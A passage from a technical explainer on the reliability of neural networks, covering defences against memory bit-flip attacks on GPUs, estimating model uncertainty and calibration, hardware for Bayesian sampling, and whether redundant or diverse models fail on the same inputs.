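Another approach is to keep the attacker's data out of the victim's section of memory, since the attacker needs data in the same section to corrupt another user's model. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card's memory between users so that they never share a section, and its confidential computing mode gives a whole GPU to one customer. Lin and colleagues say that both arrangements prevent their attack on another user's model. Both arrangements reduce flexibility, and The Next Web points out that giving every customer a separate card makes rented GPU time more expensive.

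Isolation doesn't help if the owner runs the malicious program, which could come with a downloaded model or software package. The 2026 takeover of the host required only one user on the GPU.

Memory chips can also refresh rows that are at risk. Existing chips keep a short list of frequently activated rows and give their neighbours an extra refresh. An attacker can fill this list with decoy rows, which keeps the rows used in the attack off it. A newer design, per-row activation counting, gives every row its own counter, so there is no list to fill. It should protect well even against an attacker who knows how it works, if the count that triggers a refresh is low enough for the weakest cells. But owners can't add it to the cards they have, and Lin and colleagues note that its effect on GPU speed, bandwidth and storage is still unexplored.

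### Other protections against accidents

Several other protections from earlier sections rely on faults being random, brief or confined to the arithmetic. The table shows how well each would work if an attacker changed one chosen weight in memory.

| Protection | Against accidents | Against a chosen flip in a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training with random bit errors | tolerates many scattered flips | a few critical bits may remain |
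| Hardened latches | prevent most flips in the arithmetic path | no effect, because the flip is in memory |
| Stress tests | find some defective chips | the arithmetic is healthy and passes |
| Rerunning on the same GPU | corrects one-off errors | gives the same wrong answer |
| Rerunning on a second GPU with its own copy of the weights | exposes errors on either GPU | exposes the change unless both copies have it |

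Repeating a request on a second GPU is a strong check because weak memory cells differ from chip to chip, so an attacker would have trouble making the same change on both. Repeating only one request in 100 works for finding a defective GPU but is less reliable against an attacker. Hong and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the model can make it misread one particular input while hardly changing its overall accuracy. The operator would notice only by repeating that exact request, whereas a fingerprint of the weights would show the change whatever users asked.

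## Estimating when the model itself may be wrong

Checks on the weights and arithmetic cannot detect when an intact model gives the wrong label, so a designer has to use the model itself to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong.

An answer can be doubtful because the input is ambiguous, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. A handwritten digit may look equally like a 1 and a 7, and more training examples wouldn't settle which one the writer meant. An answer can also be doubtful because of gaps in what the model has learned, which is called model uncertainty or epistemic uncertainty. The earlier photograph of the overturned truck may be perfectly sharp, and training on more varied photographs could remove the problem.

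### Measuring disagreement between networks

If a single network gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50% each, its output doesn't show the source of the uncertainty. The usual way to identify the source is to compare the predictions of several networks that fit the training data about equally well. The predictions should agree when the data determine the answer, but may differ otherwise.

The comparison uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the labels, which gives 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two labels. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the outputs of the different networks, the split that *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes as standard is

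model uncertainty = H(average of the p's) − average of the H(p)'s.

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the term subtracted from it is the ambiguity. The table shows the results for four networks choosing between "cat" and "dog".

| Probability of "cat" from each network | Total (bits) | Ambiguity | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
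| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same total, but the networks disagree only in the second. The bottom row is dangerous because if the photograph shows a dog, all four networks are wrong, yet the measured model uncertainty is zero.

For a numerical output, such as the distance to the car ahead, variance replaces entropy. If four networks all estimate 20 metres, give or take 3 metres, the doubt counts as ambiguity. If they estimate 14, 17, 23 and 26 metres, each give or take half a metre, nearly all the doubt is model uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) applies a similar split to a classifier's raw scores, before the network converts them into probabilities.

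In practice the two parts are hard to separate. Four networks may all give 50/50 because the picture is ambiguous or because none has learned anything useful about such pictures, and the formula counts both cases as ambiguity. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among the formula's known defects and cites a finding that existing estimators do little better than chance when the inputs are ambiguous. The paper instead splits the variance for each label.

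With M networks, the estimated model uncertainty can't exceed log₂ M bits, so four networks can give at most 2 bits, even with 1,000 possible labels.

Experiments confirm that estimates of ambiguity and estimates of model uncertainty overlap. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large benchmark in which the two ranked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.88. In one of the paper's own comparisons, the correlation was 0.985 for a pretrained model and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. *Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, describes results in which estimates of ambiguity detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of model uncertainty did. Estimates of model uncertainty also predicted disagreement among human labellers just as well as estimates of ambiguity did.

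*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that disagreement between networks has still been useful for choosing training examples and for detecting wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs, but that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't be cleanly separated. A designer can therefore treat high total uncertainty as a warning, but shouldn't build a system that relies on knowing which kind caused it.

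### Why a network's own confidence is a weak guide

The probability that a single network assigns to its chosen label takes much less computation to obtain, but a classifier's probabilities add up to 1 even when the input fits none of the labels. This is because its last step, softmax, raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total.

Softmax also responds to the size of the scores. If "bird" scores 4 and "truck" scores 1, the probability of "bird" is 95%. If a strange image doubles both scores, the probability rises to 99.8%, although the image contains no more evidence of a bird. Training rewards high probabilities for the right labels on the training images, but it does not directly limit the probabilities for images unlike them.

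Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. If a model's average confidence in a group is 90% and 70% of the answers are right, that group's gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average gap across groups.

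A well-calibrated model can still be unable to identify its wrong answers. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Njieutcheu Tassi, 2024) found that the methods that best separated right answers from wrong ones had larger calibration errors, and that reducing those errors made the separation worse. *Efficient and Dependable Deep Learning Systems* (Latifi, 2023) found that a confidence threshold is an unreliable filter because image classifiers make some mistakes with high confidence.

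Users of a language model mostly want to know whether it will admit that it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The rest are partial answers and refusals, so a lower rate means the model guessed less often when it couldn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

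The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, so it was wrong on about 5% of all questions. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. With a hallucination rate of 50%, it must have been right on about 65% of the questions and wrong on about 17%. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon but gave wrong answers more than three times as often.

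Scoring rules can encourage guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average. Under the net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (November 2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. These figures measure only the models' answers, but a model that guessed may still have assigned its answer a low probability, and a system that could read that probability might have caught the mistake.

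### The cost of running a model several times

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Five 14-gigabyte networks take 70 gigabytes of memory and five times the arithmetic of a single network, although five chips can run them in parallel.

Dropout sampling needs only one set of weights. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step so the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off for inference. If they leave it on and run the same input several times, each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the answers gives an estimate of the uncertainty.

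A Bayesian neural network stores a range of plausible values for each weight, usually as a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For each run, the hardware draws a new value

w = μ + σε,

where ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training makes σ small where the data determine a weight closely and leaves it larger where many values would fit. The hardware has to store two numbers per weight and generate one random number per weight in every run. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, 20 runs need about 336 million random numbers.

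In *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG*, Enciso, Niu and colleagues (2026) estimate that on a conventional digital design, a run that samples every weight uses about 6.2 times as much energy per 8-bit operation as an ordinary run. Twenty such runs would use about 124 times the energy of one ordinary run. They consider dropout simpler, and most models can use it without retraining, but they find it less expressive than sampling every weight.

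Using fewer runs saves energy but makes the estimate less precise. If half of all possible sampled networks would choose "bird", the share among 20 samples will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Halving that error takes 80 samples.

Njieutcheu Tassi compared a single network, dropout sampling, an ensemble, and an ensemble whose members also use dropout. Dropout sampling kept the accuracy of the single network, while an ensemble could improve on it. Combining the two separated right and wrong answers better than either method alone but took longer to run. His method, which averages internal features instead of dropping them at random, performed similarly to the combination and ran more than four times as fast. The results depended heavily on the dataset and the network, and the dropout methods were the most sensitive to both.

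### Faster random numbers and shared work

Ordinary circuits produce random bits easily, but turning those bits into numbers that follow a bell curve is harder. The classical Box–Muller method needs a logarithm, a square root and a cosine. *TreeGRNG* (2026) replaces this arithmetic with a binary tree of comparisons. At each branch, a circuit compares a random value with a fixed threshold, and the result narrows the range that contains the final number. Comparing with a constant takes far less circuitry than multiplying. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the two halves of the tree can also share thresholds.

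Another approach adds up several random quantities, because such sums tend towards a bell curve whatever the distribution of each quantity. Enciso and colleagues do this with ferroelectric transistors, which keep their state without power. Each random-number generator has 16 of them, which the chip programs once into random states. For each sample, a circuit switches on eight of the 16, one of 12,870 possible combinations, and adds up their currents.

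During inference the chip only reads these transistors, which avoids the wear caused by writing to them. Enciso and colleagues calculate that a design that rewrote them for every sample would fail within 30 hours, even if each transistor could withstand a trillion writes.

The table compares the energy per random number, in femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule). The 16.3 figure comes from *A 65 nm Multi-Modal Bayesian Inference Engine with 16.3 fJ/Sample Calibration-Free GRNG* (2026), which describes a chip design for checking skin lesions at home. The other values come from Enciso and colleagues.

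| Source of random numbers | Manufacturing process | Energy per number (fJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Box–Muller arithmetic on a programmable chip | 16 nm | 5,400 |
| Random bits from magnetic memory | 22 nm | 1,474 |
| Thermal noise in ordinary circuits | 65 nm | 360 |
| Skin-lesion design | 65 nm | 16.3 |
| Ferroelectric transistors | 22 nm | 0.64 |

Enciso and colleagues report a 560-fold improvement over the thermal-noise design's 360 femtojoules. The improvement over the skin-lesion design is about 25-fold, and some of it may come from the newer manufacturing process.

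A more efficient random-number generator improves the efficiency of the whole accelerator by a smaller factor. One block of this accelerator draws 4,096 random numbers per multiplication. Generating them would take about 1,475 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) at 360 femtojoules each, twice as much as the entire multiplication now takes, but it takes less than three picojoules at 0.64 femtojoules each. The circuits that convert analogue signals to digital numbers now account for 99% of the energy, so improving the generator further would save almost nothing.

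Hardware can also reuse work between samples. Multiplying an input x by a sampled weight gives

xw = xμ + x(σε),

and the first part is the same in every sample. The accelerator stores μ and σ in separate arrays, computes the first part once, and repeats only the second. A full multiplication takes 688 picojoules, and the random part alone takes 230. Twenty samples therefore take 688 + 19 × 230, or about 5,060 picojoules, compared with 13,760 if the accelerator repeated everything.

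Making only the last layer random saves even more, because the earlier layers run only once per image. Enciso and colleagues did this with a small object detector meant for drones that search for missing people. With 20 samples per image, they estimate that the accelerator could process 72 images per second at 3.7 millijoules each, not counting a few steps that need a separate processor. The estimates combine measurements of real transistors with circuit simulations, because the team hasn't built the complete accelerator.

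Dropout sampling also benefits from specialised hardware. *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares a programmable chip with a GPU for networks that process complex-valued data, such as radio signals. With three samples per input, the programmable chip was nearly 13 times as fast for a small model and 4.5 times as fast for a larger one, and drew over 90% less power. Small models leave much of a GPU idle, which probably explains part of the gap. Three samples give only a crude measure of how much the network's outputs disagree.

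### Noise as a source of samples

Some memory devices are noisy enough to supply the randomness directly. *Spintronic Bayesian Hardware Driven by Stochastic Magnetic Domain Wall Dynamics* (2025) uses the randomly shifting boundary between two magnetised regions. The device was about a thousand times as energy-efficient as conventional circuits that draw random numbers from an adjustable bell curve, and it took up a hundred-thousandth of the area. A network built on these distributions had a calibration curve close to the ideal. But the gains apply to generating one random number, and in the ferroelectric design that step was already a negligible part of the total. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explores hardware that computes with light for the same purpose.

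Memristors are resistors that keep the resistance they were last set to. *Noise-Enabled Event-Domain Computing for Memristive Neural Hardware* (Mou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses their noise as an activation function. Each neuron outputs 1 if a noisy signal exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the chance of a 1 rises smoothly with the input. A single run gives a rough answer, so the system takes a vote over 50 runs. On CIFAR-10 this reached 92.67% accuracy, compared with 92.87% for a high-precision version.

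A split vote on such a chip reflects model uncertainty, or what the model hasn't learned, only if the chip scales the noise for each weight by the σ that training produced. If noise instead shifted every weight by about the same percentage, the spread of the answers would measure how sensitive the network is to noise.

The noise source can also cause errors. In the ferroelectric design, the random numbers from each generator have a nonzero average, which would shift the weight. A one-time calibration corrects the stored mean for this, using up about 1.5 of its 8 bits of precision. The average also varies with temperature, so weights calibrated at one temperature could be slightly wrong at another. The accuracy tests didn't include temperature changes or ageing.

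Other hardware can detect doubtful answers without sampling. *Uncertainty-triggered wake-up enables energy-efficient, error-resilient edge AI with memristor front ends* (Ballet, Romdhane and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip, built with memristors, that sorts heartbeats into one normal and three abnormal types. For each type, the chip looks up how well four measurements of the heartbeat fit and adds the results to get a score. If "normal" ties with an abnormal type for the highest score, the chip flags the heartbeat as ambiguous. It also flags any output in which a type has a probability of exactly zero. The stored model contains no zeros, so such an output indicates a hardware or numerical failure.

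A larger neural network then classified the flagged heartbeats and those the chip had labelled abnormal. This raised the F1 score for abnormal types, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.94 to 0.99. The chip forwarded 99.8% of abnormal heartbeats, but only 1.5% because its output was ambiguous or invalid, and it had labelled the others abnormal. Score ties measure only ambiguity within a fixed model, so an unfamiliar heartbeat that clearly scored as "normal" would not be flagged. The test couldn't measure how often this happens with new patients, because the team split the data by heartbeat and not by patient.

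### Activation paths and uncertain values in programs

An earlier design, Ptolemy, which Gan, Qiu and colleagues published in 2020, examines how a network reached its answer. It works backwards from the chosen label through the layers and marks the neurons that contributed most to the result, which form the input's activation path. Before deployment, engineers record the paths of correctly classified training images and merge them into one reference path per label. During inference, the hardware measures how much of a new input's path lies on the reference path for the chosen label. If training images labelled "bird" usually overlap by 90% and a new one overlaps by 40%, the system treats the label as suspicious.

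Gan and colleagues built Ptolemy to detect adversarial inputs, images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong label. Special circuits and a compiler kept the slowdown to 2% in the fastest version. The method needs only one run of the network, but it can't detect a wrong answer that follows the usual path through the network for its label.

Code that uses a model's output can also discard the uncertainty estimate by treating the output as an exact number. Suppose a model estimates that an obstacle is 12 metres away, with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the program brakes for anything closer than 10 metres. If the program compares only the 12 with the 10, it doesn't brake, even though there is about a 25% chance that the obstacle is closer than 10 metres. Uncertain<T>, a programming tool from 2014 by Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, lets a variable hold a probability distribution.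 The programmer can then have the program brake if the chance that the obstacle is too close exceeds 5%, for example, and the software draws only as many samples from the distribution as it needs to decide.

Laplace, a processor design that Tsoutsouras and colleagues published in 2021, does this in hardware by storing distributions alongside ordinary values, so existing programs can use them without changes. Both approaches depend on the initial estimate. If the model's estimated standard deviation is 0.5 metres when its real error is closer to 3 metres, the calculated chance of an obstacle within 10 metres falls to about 3 in 100,000.

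### Inputs unlike the training data

Enciso and colleagues tested their search-and-rescue detector on aerial photographs with simulated fog, frost, snow and motion blur. The table compares an ordinary network with the Bayesian one, which used the random numbers its hardware would produce. Detection accuracy is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Bayesian | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, Bayesian |
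|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.055 | 0.025 |
| Motion blur | 0.796 | 0.829 | 0.148 | 0.105 |
| Snow | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.163 | 0.089 |
| Fog | 0.697 | 0.753 | 0.215 | 0.170 |
| Frost | 0.585 | 0.628 | 0.193 | 0.120 |

The Bayesian network did better in every row. It also ranked detections better, so a drone that discarded the least confident ones would miss fewer people. Averaged over all cut-offs, the share of people missed on clean images fell from 0.305 to 0.224.

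But its estimates became much less reliable in bad weather. The calibration error was 3.6 to 6.9 times as large as on clean images, and in every kind of bad weather it was higher than the ordinary network's error on clean ones. In fog, the worst confidence group had a gap of 0.41 between confidence and accuracy. The results support the claim that the hardware reduces confident failures in hazardous weather, but not Enciso and colleagues' stronger conclusion that it prevents them. An operator who chose a confidence threshold on clear days would get far more mistakes above that threshold in fog.

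These images are also a fairly mild test, because they show the same kinds of scenes and people as the training images, only with added weather effects. The overturned truck is harder, and making only the last layer random is a particular handicap there. The last layer receives a list of features h₁, h₂ and so on from the earlier layers, and the variance of a label's raw score across samples is

h₁²σ₁² + h₂²σ₂² + …

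The photograph affects this sum only through the features. If the fixed earlier layers turn the overturned truck into features typical of a bird, the samples will give "bird" as consistently as they do for a real bird. More samples or better random numbers wouldn't change this.

An ensemble of complete networks has a better chance of detecting the truck, because each member computes its own features. But the members were all trained on the same photographs and may not disagree about something those photographs don't show. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) discusses a related problem, in which estimated model uncertainty shrinks although the training data are still inadequate. It cites Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that the estimate can become small as models grow, even with little training data. An operator who replaces a small model with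 a larger one may therefore see fewer warnings even though gaps remain in what the model has learned.

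## Whether different models fail at different times

Comparing two copies of one network exposes only hardware errors, but comparing two different networks may also expose wrong predictions. Diversity is the extent to which redundant parts fail on different inputs. In a common-cause failure, several redundant parts fail together for one reason. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. When neural networks fail together, the shared cause is often their training data.

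The argument for running different models depends on all three of these premises: models built differently make different mistakes, a vote or comparison can use those differences, and the improvement is larger than one bigger model would give with the same resources.

### What correlation does to a pair of models

Suppose each of two models is wrong on a share p of inputs. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on p² of inputs. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both are wrong on p. The correlation ρ gives the position between these two cases, with 0 for independence and 1 for identical mistakes:

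P(both wrong) = p² + ρ(p − p²) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two models are each wrong on p = 1% of inputs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of inputs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on about 0.5% of inputs, or about 50 times as many, and when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about half the time.

When two models are both wrong, comparing their answers can still catch the mistake if the answers differ. If the models give the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint mistakes, about 0.3% of inputs get a wrong answer that passes the comparison. A single model would give a wrong answer on 1% of inputs, so adding the second model removes 70% of the undetected mistakes. It would remove at least 99% if the models failed independently. The comparison also raises an alarm on about 1.2% of inputs, and the first model was right in about 40% of these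 cases.

### Programs written independently

Engineers tried this idea on ordinary software first. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs.

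Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

The students had worked separately, and programs with the same faults came from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people make similar mistakes there. Testing may also remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones.

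Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small application, and said that N-version programming might still work with more versions. Its supporters attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed the experiment.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. The 69 attempts combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

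Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and voting easily corrects for a single outlier. It helped much less with the shared fault. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. If so, a program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of containing that fault, and a random group of three has a 31% chance of including at least two programs that do, enough to outvote the third.

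Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish that programs fail independently when failures are very rare. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion hours. Checking that would take over a million years of testing.

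### Different networks, similar mistakes

N-version machine learning applies the same idea to trained models. Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* measures diversity with two numbers. Coverage of errors is the share of test inputs that at least one model gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. More diverse models raise coverage and lower certainty.

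Machida trained three very different models to read handwritten digits: a convolutional neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and a support vector machine (which separates classes with a boundary). The network misread 109 of 10,000 digits and the random forest misread 293. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared about three, but they shared 82. Some digits are badly written, which makes them hard for different algorithms to read.

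Different neural network designs also help to some extent. Filipiuk and Singh, in *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety*, a study from NVIDIA, paired six image classifiers of three kinds and averaged the outputs of each pair. They measured similarity with error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. An observed agreement of 91% then gives κ = 0.5. For two models with the same error rate, κ equals the ρ used above.

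Pairs of a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which relates patches from across the whole image, were more diverse than pairs of the same kind. One convolutional network did better when paired with a transformer than with a larger convolutional network, even though the larger network was more accurate than the transformer. The mixed pairs also held up best on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images, because different kinds of damage hurt the two designs differently. But Filipiuk and Singh counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the top ten, which is too lenient for deciding whether a car should brake. All six models had also learned from the same image collections, so the study provides little evidence about objects missing from those collections.

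### Language models that make the same mistakes

There is much more data on language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average for a pair was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

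Models choose some wrong options more often than others, so two models may agree on one without having much else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each pair of models with a baseline for the same question. The correction helps explain why models agree, but it matters less to a system that compares two answers, because a shared wrong answer passes the comparison whatever its cause.

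Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, comparing only those from different developers. This may be partly because accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are on questions that are hard, ambiguous or wrongly marked.

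As models improve, they can make fewer joint mistakes even if their errors become more correlated, but a second model then corrects a smaller share of the first model's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of inputs that both models get wrong falls from 3.7% to 1.2%, but the share of the first model's mistakes that the second model gets right also falls, from 63% to 39%.

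*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found that most had very similar patterns of error, with an average correlation of 0.90. The two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), however, found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The average over three pairs of models was 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A designer therefore can't assume that two models whose errors differ on one task will also make different errors on another.

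Even accurate data on how often pairs of models fail together can lead to an underestimate of how often a whole group does. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 missed the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the mistakes that pairs shared predicted 2.6%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but a second, harder set of problems also showed more joint failures than predicted.

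### What a vote does with the differences

Even when models make different mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than one of the models alone. Machida estimated that a vote among the three digit-reading models would be right 98.07% of the time, compared with 98.91% for the neural network alone. If the models' errors were independent, the vote would be right 99.85% of the time. In the published error counts, 20 digits were misread by the network alone, and the vote would correct those. But the other two models both misread 104 digits that the network read correctly, so the right answer would not have a majority on those digits.

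The test on Colombian law had a similar result. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting provided no way to tell which answer was right.

A rough formula shows how little extra votes can add. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), N attempts with an average correlation of ρ are worth about

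N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6 votes. However many more a designer adds, the total stays below 1/ρ, or 3.3.

Real panels do about as badly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models grading other models' answers were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Giving the more accurate judges more weight, or combining the votes in other established ways, closed at most 11% of the gap to a panel of independent judges. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were worth about 1.6 independent votes.

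Comparing the models' outputs makes better use of their differences than voting does, because the system doesn't have to know which model is right. If the system accepted a digit only when all three of Machida's models agreed, it would let through at most 66 mistakes in 10,000 digits, compared with 109 for the network alone. But it would also raise an alarm on at least 373 digits. Machida therefore recommends diverse models mainly for detecting errors.

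### PolygraphMR

PolygraphMR, Latifi's 2020 design, gets its diversity by changing the input. Latifi examined six well-known image classifiers and found that nearly 10% of all their answers were wrong with a confidence above 60%. The more accurate classifiers did not make fewer of these errors. In one classifier, the errors typically involved partly hidden objects, photographs of several things, and similar classes such as two birds of prey.

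Training copies of a network from different random starting weights gave too little diversity. For a small classifier that was wrong on 25.2% of images, majority voting never reduced the error much below 20%, even with 30 copies. Requiring every copy to agree cut undetected mistakes to 1%, but it also reduced accepted correct answers from 74.7% to 40.4% of images.

PolygraphMR therefore trains several networks of the same design, each on images processed differently, for example by mirroring them, turning them upside down, or changing their contrast or brightness. During inference, each network receives the new image processed the same way as its training images. The system counts a network's vote only if that network's confidence is above a limit, and accepts a label only if it gets enough votes. Otherwise it marks the answer as unreliable. Engineers use validation images to choose the confidence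 limit and the required number of votes. For the results below, Latifi chose values that kept the number of correct answers accepted as high as with the original network.

Across six benchmarks, PolygraphMR detected on average 40.8% of the original network's mistakes with four networks and 48.2% with six. On the small classifier, six networks with differently processed inputs did better than 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights.

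Running four networks would normally take four times as much computation as running one. Latifi reduced the computation by storing numbers with fewer bits. A single AlexNet kept its accuracy with as few as 17 bits per number, while four AlexNets together in PolygraphMR kept theirs with as few as 14. The system also starts with only some of the networks and runs the rest if the answer is still unsettled. Most images needed only two. With both methods, PolygraphMR used 85.5% more energy and 86.3% more time than the original network, and detected 33.5% of the mistakes. Difficult images still need all four networks, so running them in stages doesn't shorten the longest delays.

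PolygraphMR accepts the other 66.5% of the mistakes as reliable. If the original network misclassifies 20 images in 100, PolygraphMR flags about seven of those mistakes and accepts about 13. In the accepted cases, enough networks chose the same wrong label with high confidence, although they received different versions of the image. All the networks were trained on the same photographs, and flipping or brightening a photograph adds no new information.

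### One larger model for the same cost

Latifi compares PolygraphMR with using a better network. Replacing ResNet20 with the larger DenseNet40 removed 18% of the mistakes and took 6.5 times as much arithmetic. PolygraphMR, applied to ResNet20, detected 46.3% of the mistakes using 1.6 times the resources. DenseNet40 corrects mistakes, whereas PolygraphMR only withholds the answers, so these figures don't establish a clear advantage for redundancy. A fairer comparison would use a larger network that also declines to answer when its confidence is low.

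Afrin and Machida, in *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, compare three-model systems with a strong single model, a vision transformer called ViT. The systems combine ViT with two faster convolutional networks to sort small photographs into 100 classes. In one arrangement, all three models run and vote. In another, the two fast networks run first, and the system runs ViT and takes a vote only if they disagree. Neither arrangement gives an answer if all three models disagree.

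The published reliability for these votes, 93.4%, must count only the images that received an answer. Letting ViT decide every disagreement gives every image an answer, so it must produce at least as many right answers in total as these votes do, yet its published figure is lower, at 91.7%. The table converts the results to shares of all images.

| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Time per image |
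|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT alone | 91.8% | 8.3% | – | 8.3 ms |
| Three models, all vote | 89.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 19.2 ms |
| Three models, ViT only when needed | 89.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 11.3 ms |
| Four models, all vote | 85.0% | 4.0% | 11.0% | 23.5 ms |

Three models together give about two fewer wrong answers per 100 images than ViT alone, but also two fewer right ones. ViT might do as well by itself if it declined to answer on the 3.9% of images where it was least confident. Redundancy did not improve accuracy on an easier test with ten classes, where the best three-model system was right on 98.67% of the images it answered and ViT alone was right on 98.69% of all the images.

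Diversity is also hard to get from one language model by simple means. *Model Capability Dominates* tested giving the same model different strategies, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, for each attempt at competition mathematics. The paper concludes that this doesn't work and that the model's ability matters far more.

The third premise therefore holds only in some cases. Extra models are most useful when they are about equally accurate, differ in design, and run in a system that can respond safely to a refusal. If one model is much better than the others, a vote will often overrule it when it is right, and the money is probably better spent on that model.

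### Different cameras and different methods

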